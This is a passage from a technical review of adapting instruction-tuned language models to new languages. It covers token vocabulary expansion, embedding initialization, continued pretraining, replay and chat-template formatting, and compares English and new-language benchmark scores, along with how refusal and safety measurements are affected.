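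The early comparisons used base models. Mundra and colleagues expanded the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B from 32,000 to 57,000 tokens to cover Hindi, Tamil, Russian and German, then tested the model without further training. When the new tokens were given purely random vectors, the model scored zero on translation, summarization and question answering, even in English. When they were given the average of the existing vocabulary's vectors, it scored 77.4 on English question answering.

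Random vectors do more damage than the zero-score example suggests, because their scores scatter around zero and the highest of 25,000 is typically about four standard deviations above it. If that score is higher than the best score among the old tokens, the model picks a new token even with greedy decoding.

Tejaswi and colleagues tested how much the choice of initialization still matters after training. They added 10,000 Hindi tokens to the base version of Llama 2 7B and continued pretraining on 100,000 Hindi documents. On English-to-Hindi translation, the model scored 17.8 with random initialization, 25.2 with mean initialization and 24.3 with FOCUS. FOCUS sets each new token's embedding to a weighted average of the embeddings of the old tokens most similar to it in a separate set of word vectors. Mean initialization was therefore at least as good as FOCUS on this test, and training didn't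 make up for random initialization.

The adapted model also lost 11 points on an English test of factual knowledge. It was given new tokens and Hindi training text together, so we can't tell from this result which caused the loss. Separating their effects requires training the same model with and without added tokens, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did with instruct models.

#### A larger comparison in Hindi

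In *Beyond Initialization Loss*, Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 methods on Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano, though it is unclear whether they used the base or the instruct version. They added 25,600 Hindi tokens and measured the loss on Hindi text before training and after 50 updates.

| Starting vectors | Loss before training | Loss after 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
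| Vocabulary average, with slight noise | 13.35 | 5.53 |
| Average of the old Hindi tokens, with slight noise | 10.88 | 4.74 |
| FOCUS, using only old Hindi tokens | 7.55 | 3.28 |
| Mean initialization | 7.50 | 2.81 |
| Mean initialization, input vectors lengthened | 7.37 | 2.75 |
| Mean initialization, input and output vectors lengthened | 17.62 | 2.91 |
| Best method | 7.26 | 2.72 |

The vocabulary average, now the default in Hugging Face software, did worst after 50 updates. Its initial loss of 13.35 was higher than the 11.96 that guessing evenly among all 156,672 tokens would give. The method keeps new tokens from interfering with English text by giving them little probability, but that is too little for Hindi text, where they belong.

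Averaging shortens vectors, and lengthening the new input vectors to match those of old Hindi tokens made up for this. Doing the same in the output head more than doubled the initial loss, because longer output vectors produce more extreme scores. The best method lengthened only the input vectors and gave longer pieces more weight when averaging the output vectors. Its advantage over plain mean initialization was small, and Joshi and colleagues say the differences among the top methods shrink as training continues.

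The choice probably matters more to developers with little training text. In this experiment, 50 updates used about 420 million tokens, more than twice what OLMo 2 saw of each new language. On a Hindi knowledge exam, the best method led the vocabulary average by 25 points after 500 updates and by 6 after 3,500. A project with only a few hundred million tokens might have to stop training while the gap is wide.

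Poor starting values for the new tokens might also increase forgetting. When all the weights train together, as they did here, large errors on the new tokens change the inner layers as well as the new rows, and some of those changes could harm older behavior. Joshi and colleagues didn't compare English losses across methods. The model trained with their best method on about 50 billion tokens, half of them Hindi, scored 74.4 on an English exam, compared with 74.8 for the model without added tokens.

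#### Learning the vectors from the model itself

Dobler and colleagues looked for a vector that would make the model behave as if it had read the old pieces. Their method, token distillation, runs the unchanged model on a short text that contains the word in pieces and records its internal vectors at the positions after the word. It then runs the model with the single new token and adjusts that token's vector e* to minimize the average squared difference:

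min over e* of the average of ‖h_new(e*) − h_old‖²

Here h_old and h_new are the internal vectors at matching positions. All the model's weights stay frozen. The method needs at most 25 snippets of text per token, and one GPU can process 2,500 new tokens in under ten minutes.

Dobler and colleagues tested base and instruct models. The table shows two of the instruct models, with only the training each method needs to set the new vectors. For the definitions, each model had to explain newly added medical words, and a larger model judged whether the explanations were correct.

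| Starting vectors | OLMo 2 7B Instruct, medical questions | OLMo 2 7B Instruct, correct definitions | Llama 3 8B Instruct, French questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new tokens | 61.3 | 96.9% | 72.1 |
| Random | 53.9 | 0.0% | 51.5 |
| Mean initialization | 58.0 | 24.2% | 61.7 |
| New rows trained to predict text | 58.7 | 57.0% | 70.1 |
| Token distillation | 61.2 | 89.5% | 72.9 |

With mean initialization, OLMo 2 lost only 3.3 points on multiple-choice questions but could correctly define fewer than a quarter of the new words, so multiple-choice tests don't detect much of the disturbance.

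Adding tokens did not clearly lower instruct models' scores more than base models'. For the three Llama versions that Dobler and colleagues tested in both forms, mean initialization lowered scores on the medical questions by an average of 5.8 points for the base models and 6.2 for the instruct models. But these questions don't measure refusal, and the comparison covers only the models right after expansion, before any continued pretraining.

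Token distillation can't set a new token's output vector, because the original model never had that token to predict. Dobler and colleagues suggest training the output vectors to predict text, setting them with another method, or setting them to zero. Zeros would give every new token a score of exactly 0, which would be disastrous in a model with a small Z, though harmless if Z is large. Token distillation failed in a similar way in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, which uses one table for input and output vectors. One new vector grew so long that the model wrote that token every time, and none of the definitions the model gave were correct.

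Further training reduces the gap between initialization methods but does not eliminate it. When Dobler and colleagues added 1,000 Arabic tokens to the base model Mistral 7B, token distillation beat mean initialization by 8 points at the start and by 2 points after a short period of training.

### Replacing the whole vocabulary

Some developers replace the old vocabulary instead of adding to it. This avoids enlarging the output head, but it discards rows that the model learned over the whole of pretraining. *VRCP*, by Nozaki, Nakashima and colleagues, replaces only the entries that are unique to the source tokenizer.

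Replacing the entire vocabulary can preserve most of a base model's ability. *TokAlign* (2025) replaces Pythia's 50,300-token vocabulary with Gemma's 256,000-token vocabulary. It matches each new token to old ones by how they are used in text, then trains the model further. The model kept 97.6% of its original performance. *TokAlign++* (2026) raised that to 98.3%, and to 99.4% with Llama 3's vocabulary, which shares more tokens with Pythia's than Gemma's does.

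These results don't carry over easily to an instruct model. Expansion leaves most English text in its old tokens, so the model still uses rows from its post-training to read a harmful request and write "I cannot". After a full replacement, much of that English may use new rows, and the developer has to carry over the chat template's special tokens separately. Replacement also tends to need a lot of text. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) cites earlier work in which models got worse after a major tokenizer change unless they had extensive continued pretraining. A developer with only 200 million tokens of Amharic would have little text for relearning English as well.

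## Llama 3.1 and Qwen with and without added tokens in seven languages

Vocabulary expansion changes both the text a model learns from and the tokens that make up that text. Separating their effects requires training the same instruct model on the same language with and without new tokens, as Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) did in *ElChat*, later retitled *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*. The paper is mainly about a repair method, so most of the text-only results are in the appendix. Averaged over the languages, text alone caused most of the loss in instruction following in the two older models. New tokens further weakened English math, and in the newest model they lowered every chat score.

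### Two runs for each language

The seven languages were Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. The researchers left out languages in Latin script because those usually gain less from new tokens. They adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B to all seven languages, and a newer and larger model, Qwen3 14B, to Amharic, Bengali and Telugu.

The researchers sampled 250,000 web documents for each language, except Amharic and Burmese, which had fewer, so they used everything available. Each run took 30,517 updates of about 16,000 tokens, or 500 million tokens. Before the runs with vocabulary expansion, they added 10,000 tokens and set their vectors by mean initialization.

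In the runs with vocabulary expansion, training changed only the embedding matrix, the output head, and the first two and last two layers, which make up about a quarter of the weights in the two smaller models. The researchers wanted to adjust the parts most involved in reading and writing the new language and leave the rest alone. They say only that the text-only runs used continued pretraining on the same data. Those runs probably trained the same parts, since the researchers would have had reason to mention a difference, but they don't confirm this.

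The "text alone" effect here therefore includes changes to the old embedding rows while most of the inner layers stayed frozen. Smith and colleagues found that a similar setup badly damaged their model's writing but preserved its knowledge. Training every layer on the same text might have caused less damage, or a different kind.

The paired runs also used the same number of tokens for different amounts of text. Amharic takes about three and a half times as many tokens with Qwen2.5's original vocabulary as with the expanded one, so the expanded model was trained on about three and a half times as much Amharic text in its 500 million tokens. The whole Amharic collection contains only 509 million characters, so much of it must have been repeated during that training. Some of the damage that appears to come from the new tokens could come from this extra text. But a developer training on the same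 documents with the old vocabulary would need three and a half times as many updates, which could do more damage than the text-only runs did.

### English scores after each kind of training

The table gives average scores in English. The AlpacaEval averages cover only Amharic, Bengali and Telugu, as do all the Qwen3 averages. MT-Bench is scored out of 5 here.

| Model | Test | Before | Text only | Text and new tokens |
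|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 73 | 30 | 34 |
| | GSM8K | 84 | 49 | 33 |
| | MT-Bench | 3.93 | 2.48 | 2.52 |
| | AlpacaEval | 34.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 70 | 37 | 40 |
| | GSM8K | 70 | 67 | 51 |
| | MT-Bench | 4.19 | 3.34 | 3.37 |
| | AlpacaEval | 30.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | IFEval | 65 | 61 | 55 |
| | GSM8K | 83 | 83 | 68 |
| | MT-Bench | 4.24 | 4.18 | 3.90 |
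| | AlpacaEval | 30.7 | 20.5 | 8.1 |

Continued pretraining on text alone, without added tokens, cut the IFEval scores of Llama and Qwen2.5 by about half or more. The models with new tokens averaged three or four points higher than the text-only models, but that is weak evidence that the tokens helped. Llama's text-only Amharic run scored 18, which pulls down its text-only average. Without Amharic, Llama averages 32.5 with text alone and 34.5 with new tokens.

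That Amharic run's score on English reading comprehension fell from 91% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, yet the model still solved 46% of the GSM8K problems. Those problems are in English, so the model could still read English, but it may have lost the ability to answer in multiple-choice format.

The new tokens had a clearer effect on GSM8K. They lowered the average score by about 16 points in both Llama and Qwen2.5, and by 15 in Qwen3. Scores were lower with new tokens in 15 of the 17 pairs of runs. The exceptions were Llama in Bengali and Qwen2.5 in Burmese.

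Training on text alone, without new tokens, reduced Llama's AlpacaEval score from 34.4% to 2.1%. Llama also scored about 2% with new tokens, but this doesn't show that the tokens were harmless, because the score could hardly fall further. Qwen2.5's scores were nearly as low.

IFEval scores could have fallen further. Base models that went through the same vocabulary expansion averaged 13 for Llama and 16 for Qwen2.5, less than half of what the expanded instruct models scored. Still, training on text alone may have already broken many of the responses that new tokens would have broken. Qwen3 gives some support to this idea, because training on text alone did little harm to its IFEval score, and the new tokens lowered the score in all three languages. The Llama and Qwen2.5 results may therefore understate how much new tokens harm instruction following.

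### Why English math suffered

The effect of the new tokens on math varied widely by language. Without them, Qwen2.5 scored between 60 and 71 on GSM8K after training on each language. With them, its scores ranged from 29 after Tamil to 74 after Burmese, compared with 70 for the original model. Llama scored only 7 after Telugu.

Qwen2.5 retained its arithmetic ability after continued pretraining on Tamil. Yamaguchi and colleagues raised its score from 29 back to 71 without further training, by combining its weights with those of the original model. Something had prevented the model from using the ability or from giving the answer in the required form.

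The translation results suggest what might have gone wrong. When the expanded Qwen2.5 models translated into English, at most 71% of the tokens they wrote came from the original vocabulary. The researchers chose the new tokens for languages in other scripts, so English text should need few of them, and at least some of the output was probably in the new language. The researchers also say the repaired models stop at about the right point, which implies that the unrepaired ones tended to keep writing. A model that switches to Tamil halfway through a solution, or keeps writing after the answer, could fail an exact-match test like GSM8K even if its arithmetic was right. Reading the failed answers would be an easy way to check this explanation.

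The result was the opposite for math problems in the new languages. On MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems translated by humans, all three models scored higher in Bengali and Telugu with new tokens than with text alone. Qwen2.5 solved 27% of the Telugu problems with new tokens and 14% without, but its English score was much lower with the new tokens (44% compared with 71%).

### When the model already knows the language

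Qwen3 officially supports Bengali and Telugu, but not Amharic. It was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5, covering 119 languages and dialects. The effect of each change is clearest when the three languages are considered separately.

| Qwen3 14B | AlpacaEval, text only | AlpacaEval, new tokens | Reading in the language, before | Text only | New tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
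| Amharic | 10.1 | 8.4 | 53% | 76% | 78% |
| Bengali | 24.2 | 9.1 | 84% | 83% | 74% |
| Telugu | 27.1 | 6.7 | 76% | 76% | 65% |

The original model scored 30.7 on AlpacaEval. In Amharic, training on text alone accounts for more than 90% of the total drop in score. In Telugu, it accounts for only 15%, and adding new tokens accounts for the rest.

Prior knowledge of the language could produce this pattern. A model that already predicts Telugu well makes small errors on Telugu text, so training changes its weights little. If the developer replaces familiar sequences of tokens with new ones, the model has to relearn how to predict the same text. The resulting large errors change layers that the model also uses for English. Amharic text is unfamiliar to the model even with the original tokens, so training on it already causes most of the damage and new tokens add little.

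This comparison covers only three languages, with one pair of runs each, and Amharic differs from the other two in more than Qwen3's familiarity with it. But the same idea could explain why text alone affected Qwen3 so much less than the older models. The choice of languages doesn't explain the gap, because on the same three languages, text alone left IFEval averages of 28 for Llama, 40 for Qwen2.5 and 61 for Qwen3.

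### What the new tokens bought

The damage to English comes with two benefits, better performance in the new language and faster generation. Each cell in the next table gives the score before training, after training on text alone, and after training on text with new tokens. chrF scores summaries and translations by comparing their character sequences with those in a reference text. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

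| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries in the language | 22 / 20 / 33 | 22 / 25 / 33 | 24 / 24 / 28 |
| Translation from English | 27 / 33 / 41 | 19 / 36 / 35 | 30 / 35 / 30 |
| Reading comprehension | 54 / 30 / 55 | 50 / 71 / 75 | 71 / 78 / 72 |
| Exam in several subjects | 37 / 27 / 35 | 37 / 49 / 50 | 50 / 54 / 43 |
| Math problems | 21 / 7 / 27 | 15 / 19 / 33 | 26 / 23 / 29 |
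| Translation into English | 48 / 39 / 34 | 38 / 43 / 37 | 53 / 58 / 48 |

The exam covers Amharic, Bengali, Sinhala and Telugu for the two smaller models, and the math problems cover Bengali and Telugu.

Llama did better with new tokens than with text alone on all five tests in the new languages, partly because its text-only runs did so poorly. They scored 30% on reading comprehension, which is close to guessing and far below the original model's 54%. Llama's base version also got worse at this test when the researchers trained it on text alone, so the loss of post-training can't be the whole explanation. The researchers used the same learning rate for every model, and a lower one might have made Llama's text-only runs more competitive.

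Qwen2.5 gives a cleaner comparison, because training on text alone improved it on every test in the table. Adding new tokens raised its scores by a further eight points on summaries and four on reading comprehension, but by almost nothing on the exam or on translation from English. All three models translated into English worse with new tokens than with text alone.

The summary scores may exaggerate the benefit of adding tokens. Every model could write at most 128 tokens for a summary or a translation. A model with the old vocabulary needs several times as many tokens for the same text, so the limit may have cut off its answers. That would lower its chrF score even if everything it wrote was good. The limit is less likely to affect reading comprehension, where new tokens helped Qwen2.5 only slightly.

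The gain in speed is much more certain. On average, the versions of Llama and Qwen2.5 with added tokens ran two to six times as fast in the new languages as the originals, depending on the model and task, while training on text alone gave no speedup. Llama with added tokens wrote Amharic summaries about 11 times as fast. Qwen3 wrote summaries about three times as fast but was only 13% faster on multiple-choice questions.

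For Llama or Qwen2.5, vocabulary expansion is therefore often a reasonable choice if users will mostly write in the new language. Training on new-language text alone already causes most of the harm to English instruction following, and adding tokens makes the model much faster and usually better in the new language. The added tokens would do more harm to a service that also has to solve math problems in English.

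Adding tokens to Qwen3 for Bengali or Telugu is hard to justify except for speed. Its exam score fell from 58% before adaptation to 39% with the new tokens in Bengali, and from 55% to 38% in Telugu. Continued pretraining without new tokens barely changed its reading comprehension in either language, so a developer might do better not to continue pretraining on this text at all.

### Why the safety scores don't measure refusal

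Yamaguchi and colleagues also report three safety scores in the new languages, from ToxiGen, TruthfulQA and ImplicitHate, a collection of indirectly worded hate speech. The ToxiGen and ImplicitHate scores reflect how likely the model is to produce harmless sentences rather than harmful ones. Both come from the probabilities the model gives to existing sentences, so they don't measure whether the model refuses harmful requests.

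Scores on both tests rose after adaptation. Llama's average on ToxiGen was 9% before adaptation, 14% after training on text alone and 20% when new tokens were also added. The researchers treat this as an improvement in safety. But the original instruct models, which had lost none of their post-training, usually scored lowest on both tests, while the adapted models had lost half or more of their IFEval scores. This ranking would be unlikely if the two tests measured refusal.

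Adding tokens may affect the scores directly. Qwen3's average on ToxiGen stayed at 11% after training on text alone but rose to 26% with new tokens. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so splitting the sentence differently can change its probability, and therefore the score, even if the model is still as likely to write hateful text. Learning the language better might also raise the score. The published averages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

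TruthfulQA is even less informative for Llama. After training on text alone, its accuracy was 0% in Amharic and Tamil, 6% in Bengali, 71% in Telugu and 94% in Sinhala. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test usually gets some questions right, so the models that scored 0% more likely chose answers by some feature unrelated to truth, such as position in the list. Llama also scored only 27% to 34% on reading comprehension in these five languages after the same training, so it is doubtful that the models understood the questions.

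#### A direct test of refusal

No published study seems to have measured an instruct model's refusals before and after vocabulary expansion. Such a test is possible in at least some of the seven languages. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports refusal rates separately from the share of safe answers. On this benchmark, Qwen1.5 7B, an older relative of the models above, refused 21.6% of prompts in Bengali and 22.4% in Gujarati.

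A test that counts only harmful answers could be badly misleading for models like these. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gave the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. In Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the base model gave harmful answers to an average of 3.5% of the prompts and the instruct model to 4.3%. The lower rate doesn't show that the base model was safer. It had never been through post-training, and more than half of its replies ran on until they reached the length limit. An expanded model that fails to stop could get a low harm score in the same way.

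For this reason, *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports refusals separately. It detects them by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", so it would miss a refusal in Burmese unless the search included Burmese phrases.

A language model can judge the replies instead, but it also has to be able to read them. *AfriGuard* (2026) used two evaluators. The first found low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of the African languages tested, and higher rates for the same prompts in English. The second found more refusals in the African languages than the first did, possibly because it accepted longer inputs and so cut off less of the text. Text is especially likely to be cut off in languages that a tokenizer splits into many pieces.

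Yamaguchi and colleagues have released their adapted models, so much of the experiment needs no new training. A good start would be to test the original, text-only and expanded versions of Qwen3 on harmful and harmless requests in English and Telugu. Training on Telugu text alone barely affected Qwen3's chat scores, so if only the expanded version refused less often, the new tokens would be the likely cause. Readers of Telugu would have to separate real refusals from harmful answers and unusable replies. The English replies would also show whether the expanded model still opens with "I cannot" or switches to Telugu first.

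## English passages and chat markers in the training text

Training on raw text in the new language caused most of the loss in instruction following in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, even when no tokens were added to the vocabulary. Developers need that text to teach the language, but they can choose what to mix with it and how to format it. Researchers have tried mixing in some English or some old instructions, and putting chat markers around the new text. Old instructions and chat markers both seem to preserve conversational ability, but there is very little evidence on how any of these methods affects refusal.

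### English web text

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained models on a new language with and without English. They adapted four base models (Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) to Basque, and also adapted Llama 2 7B to Arabic and Indonesian. For each model and language, they did one run with 20% English tokens and one with no English. Each run took 10,000 updates of about a million tokens, enough to go through the 4.7 billion tokens of Basque about twice. They trained all the weights and left the vocabulary unchanged.

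They measured perplexity (*e* raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better) on unseen text in the new language. They also gave the models multiple-choice exams in the language and a test of their own called Copain, which measures how well a model learns from examples in its prompt. A Copain prompt might show "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", followed by a new list. The model has to infer that the answer is the largest number. Because the prompt contains no words, a model's poor Basque can't explain a low score.

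Each cell gives the score before training, after training with English, and after training without it.

| Model and new language | Perplexity | Exams in the language | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 23.64 / 3.35 / 3.58 | 27.4 / 34.1 / 28.9 | 44.7 / 43.4 / 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 13.66 / 2.82 / 2.79 | 29.5 / 42.5 / 35.2 | 49.2 / 47.8 / 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 2.18 / 1.73 / 1.82 | 42.3 / 55.8 / 54.8 | 41.3 / 42.0 / 41.2 |
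| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 2.28 / 1.52 / 1.48 | 42.2 / 49.4 / 46.0 | 51.9 / 50.2 / 43.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 4.36 / 2.09 / 2.12 | 32.5 / 34.3 / 32.7 | 44.7 / 32.6 / 23.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 6.27 / 3.25 / 3.05 | 26.7 / 30.8 / 26.9 | 44.7 / 30.8 / 27.3 |

Leaving out English made almost no difference to perplexity, but it lowered the exam and Copain scores in all six pairs, by amounts that varied a lot. Llama 3.1, which already predicted Basque fairly well, kept its Copain score with or without English. Even with English in the mixture, Llama 2 lost 12 points on Copain in Arabic and 14 in Indonesian.

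When Llama 2 7B trained on Basque alone, its Copain score fell to nearly zero within the first few updates, then slowly recovered to less than half its starting value. The exam scores of the two runs didn't clearly differ until around update 3,000, and their perplexity curves looked alike throughout.

The weights also moved farther without English, seven times as far after 100 updates and 15 times as far after 1,000. This fits the idea that forgetting grows with the distance moved. Elhady and colleagues also report that the run without English moved farther in its first ten updates than the run with English did in all 10,000. That is hard to reconcile with their settings, because the learning rate rose gradually over the first 1,000 updates and should have reached only about 1% of its peak by the tenth, so the exact ratios may be unreliable.

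Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026), in *EstLLM*, found a similar benefit from mixed text when they adapted the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to Estonian. After training on Estonian alone, the model's average on three English tests fell from 76.9 to 67.0. When they added English, code, math and web documents with synthetic instructions, it fell only to 75.4. The mixture also gave a higher Estonian average, 69.5 compared with 64.1. However, it contained about four times as much text in total, which may explain some of the Estonian gain.

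### Using less English

Because the damage came early, Elhady and colleagues tried including English only in the first 1,000 updates. Llama 2 7B then scored 35.1 on the Basque exams and 42.9 on Copain, about the same as with English throughout. If English was still 20% of the text in those updates, it made up 2% of the whole run.

This shortcut may be of little use to a small project. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 200 million tokens for each OLMo 2 language, enough for only about 200 of these updates. Counted in tokens, the whole run would fall within the period in which Elhady and colleagues kept the English. A developer with that little text should probably mix in English throughout.

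Elhady and colleagues also tried to do without English by averaging the weights as training went on. For Basque, they replaced the weights after every update with

θₜ = 0.92 θₜ₋₁ + 0.08 θ′ₜ

where θₜ₋₁ holds the weights before the update and θ′ₜ the weights after it. With no English at all, Llama 2 7B scored 34.9 on the exams and 42.7 on Copain, nearly matching the run with English.

It isn't clear why this worked. If an update changes the weights by u, then θ′ₜ = θₜ₋₁ + u, and the formula simplifies to θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + 0.08u. Averaging at every update is therefore the same as keeping 8% of each update, or lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 8 × 10⁻⁶. But preliminary runs at a similar rate, 10⁻⁵, gave very different results, with the model scoring only 27.4 on the exams and 29.4 on Copain. Those runs may have been shorter, or the code may compute the average differently from the printed formula.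 Until someone explains the discrepancy, adding English is the safer choice.

Training on Basque text alone with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, also preserved most of the Copain score (39.6), but it barely raised the exam score above the original model's.

### What the base models suggest about post-training

Elhady and colleagues used only base models, and Copain measures an ability that models learn in pretraining, so their experiments don't directly test abilities learned in post-training. But their results show that an ability can collapse while the loss on the new language improves normally. A developer who tracks only that loss could miss a similar collapse in instruction following or refusal.

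English web text is less likely to protect instruction following and refusal as well as it protected Copain scores. Web pages let a model practice reading English and continuing patterns, but they contain few conversations and hardly any refusals. SEA-LION v3 lost most of its instruction following even though a quarter of its training text was English. Ordinary English text may even weaken the effects of post-training, since Zhang and colleagues used it to move instruction-tuned models back toward their base versions.

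### Mixing in old instructions

To protect chat behavior more directly, a developer can mix in examples of it, a method called replay. The two-weight example from earlier helps explain how replay works. There the old loss had a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of 8 in the first weight, and the new text pulled on that weight with a gradient of −1. Suppose a share s of the training consists of old examples, and the first weight has moved a distance x. The weight stops moving when the two pulls balance:

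(1 − s)(−1) + s(0.5 + 8x) = 0

If old examples make up 20% of the training, the weight settles at x = 0.44 and the old loss rises by 0.98. If they make up half, the weight settles at 0.06 and the old loss rises by only 0.05. Without old examples, the weight keeps moving. Old examples pull harder on the weight as the old behavior gets worse, so replaying them limits the damage but doesn't fully prevent it. In real training, the new text also pulls less as the model learns the language, so a smaller share of old examples may be enough.

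Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, tested replay by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for four passes on 3.5 billion tokens of Basque text, with and without instructions.

The model had written the instructions itself. When an instruct model receives only the start of a user's turn, it makes up a plausible request and can then answer it. The researchers used a million of these English conversations, about 350 million tokens in total. For some runs, they also had a Basque-adapted base model translate the conversations into Basque.

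About 1,680 Basque speakers then made 12,890 judgments, comparing pairs of answers without any reference answer. The arena score in the table summarizes these judgments. The math scores come from MGSM, and all the shares are calculated from the token counts.

| Training text | Instructions in the mixture | Basque arena | English math | Spanish math | English reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 722 | 87.2 | 78.8 | 92.7 |
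| Basque text only | 0% | 942 | 68.4 | 61.2 | 90.2 |
| With English instructions | 9% | 1038 | 81.2 | 73.2 | 91.0 |
| With Basque instructions | 13% | 1050 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 90.7 |
| With both | 20% | 1050 | 84.8 | 72.8 | 90.9 |

Adding English instructions prevented about two thirds of the loss in both English and Spanish math, although the researchers had added no Spanish text. So some of what the instructions preserved was not specific to one language. Basque instructions helped much less with English math but just as much with conversation in Basque.

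Adding English instructions raised the arena score by 96 points. A model with that lead would win about 63% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale, but 56% by the formula printed in the paper.

Replay lowered scores on two English common-sense tests, PIQA and XStoryCloze, where the model trained with English instructions scored six to seven points below the model trained on Basque text alone. As a result, the two models had almost the same average over nine English tests, 74.4 and 73.7. Sainz and colleagues didn't use IFEval, and their math prompts included worked examples, which may have helped models that had partly lost the ability to answer.

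#### Safety after replay

The safety test in this study was very small, with 50 prompts in each language, some harmful and some harmless. All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which implies that 25 of the 50 were harmful. The table gives the number of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | English | Basque |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| The same, after Basque text and English instructions | 4 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
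| Llama 3.1 8B base, after the same training | 5 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 2 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| The same, after Basque text and English instructions | 1 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The 8B model gave more harmful answers after training and the 70B model gave fewer, but there were so few prompts that chance could explain either change. Sainz and colleagues also suspect that the original 8B model seemed safe in Basque partly because it understood the prompts poorly and gave incoherent replies.

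The researchers conclude that much of the original model's safety carried over. Their comparison with the base model suggests this, especially in Basque. But they did not run the safety test on the model trained only on Basque text, so the results can't show whether the instructions protected refusal. They also did not try to include refusals in the instruction data, which they generated by prompting for general requests, code, math, arithmetic and translation.

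### Choosing what to replay

A developer who doesn't have the model's original post-training data might use someone else's instructions instead, but this could worsen forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and replayed either text the model had generated itself or pretraining text from the Olmo 3 project. Replaying the Olmo text with the ordinary next-token loss caused more forgetting than using no replay. They think this happened because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text on top of Verilog.

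They avoided this problem by replacing the next-token loss on the replayed text with a penalty for changing the model's predictions:

L_total = L_new + λ D_KL(p_old ‖ p_θ)

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which at each position is the sum over all tokens w of p_old(w) log[p_old(w) / p_θ(w)], and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the new model's predictions match the old model's exactly, as they do at the start of training, so it doesn't affect the weights at first. With this penalty, replaying either kind of text almost eliminated forgetting.

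The researchers measured forgetting only with multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, and the text their model generated for replay resembled web documents rather than conversations. To protect refusal, a developer would probably need to apply the penalty to harmful requests followed by the original model's refusals. That model can generate the refusals in English, so nobody would need to write examples in the new language.

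Replaying refusals during language adaptation could make models refuse more harmless requests. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) found this risk when it replayed 500 safety examples while training models on tasks other than language adaptation, though the replay also reduced compliance with harmful requests.

Raw training text can also include refusals. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) converted harmful documents into requests with refusals and added them to the pretraining text, partly to make refusal harder to erode in later fine-tuning. No published study seems to have added refusals to raw text in a new language and compared refusal rates before and after training.

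### Putting the text inside the chat template

Chen and Lee (2024), in *InstructionCP*, instead changed the layout of the new text. Chen, Hwang and Lee (2025) later published the work as a workshop paper. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Traditional Chinese and arranged each piece of text as follows:

1. The token that begins every text.
2. The markers that open the user's turn, with no message after them.
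3. The marker that ends a turn.
4. The markers that open the assistant's turn.
5. The Chinese text.
6. The marker that ends a turn.

The model therefore trained as if it had written the Chinese text in reply to an empty message. The loss was still the ordinary next-token loss.

The Chinese text was 0.1 billion tokens of questions and answers from an instruction dataset, not ordinary web text. The researchers split it so that each question and each answer became a separate piece. About half the pieces therefore had a user's question in the assistant's turn. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on the same text without the template.

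| Test | Original model | Trained without template | Trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in Chinese, Chinese prompts | 9% | 49% | 99% |
| Answers in English, English prompts | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| MT-Bench, English (out of 10) | 7.8 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| MT-Bench, Chinese (out of 10) | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| ToxiGen toxicity, English | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| ToxiGen toxicity, Chinese | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
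| TruthfulQA, English | 51.6 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Chinese | 52.7 | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| MMLU | 67.2 | 66.1 | 65.6 |

The English MT-Bench scores are the best evidence that the template matters. The copy of the model trained without it lost 3.5 points, while the copy trained with it lost only 0.2, although both trained on the same text and kept nearly all their knowledge. Chen and Lee noticed that the copy trained without the template added irrelevant text and seemed to have lost the ability to end a conversation.

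The gain on the Chinese version is harder to interpret, because the researchers told the judge to give zero to any answer not in Chinese. The original model usually answered in English, so its score of 4.1 is a poor measure of the quality of its answers. A smaller experiment in Japanese used the same rule and had a similar result, with scores of 4.9 for the original model, 4.8 without the template and 6.6 with it.

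Toxicity in Chinese nearly doubled without the template and hardly changed with it. Chen and Lee take this as a sign that the model kept what it had learned from human feedback, but neither ToxiGen nor TruthfulQA measures refusal.

#### Whether this would work with web text

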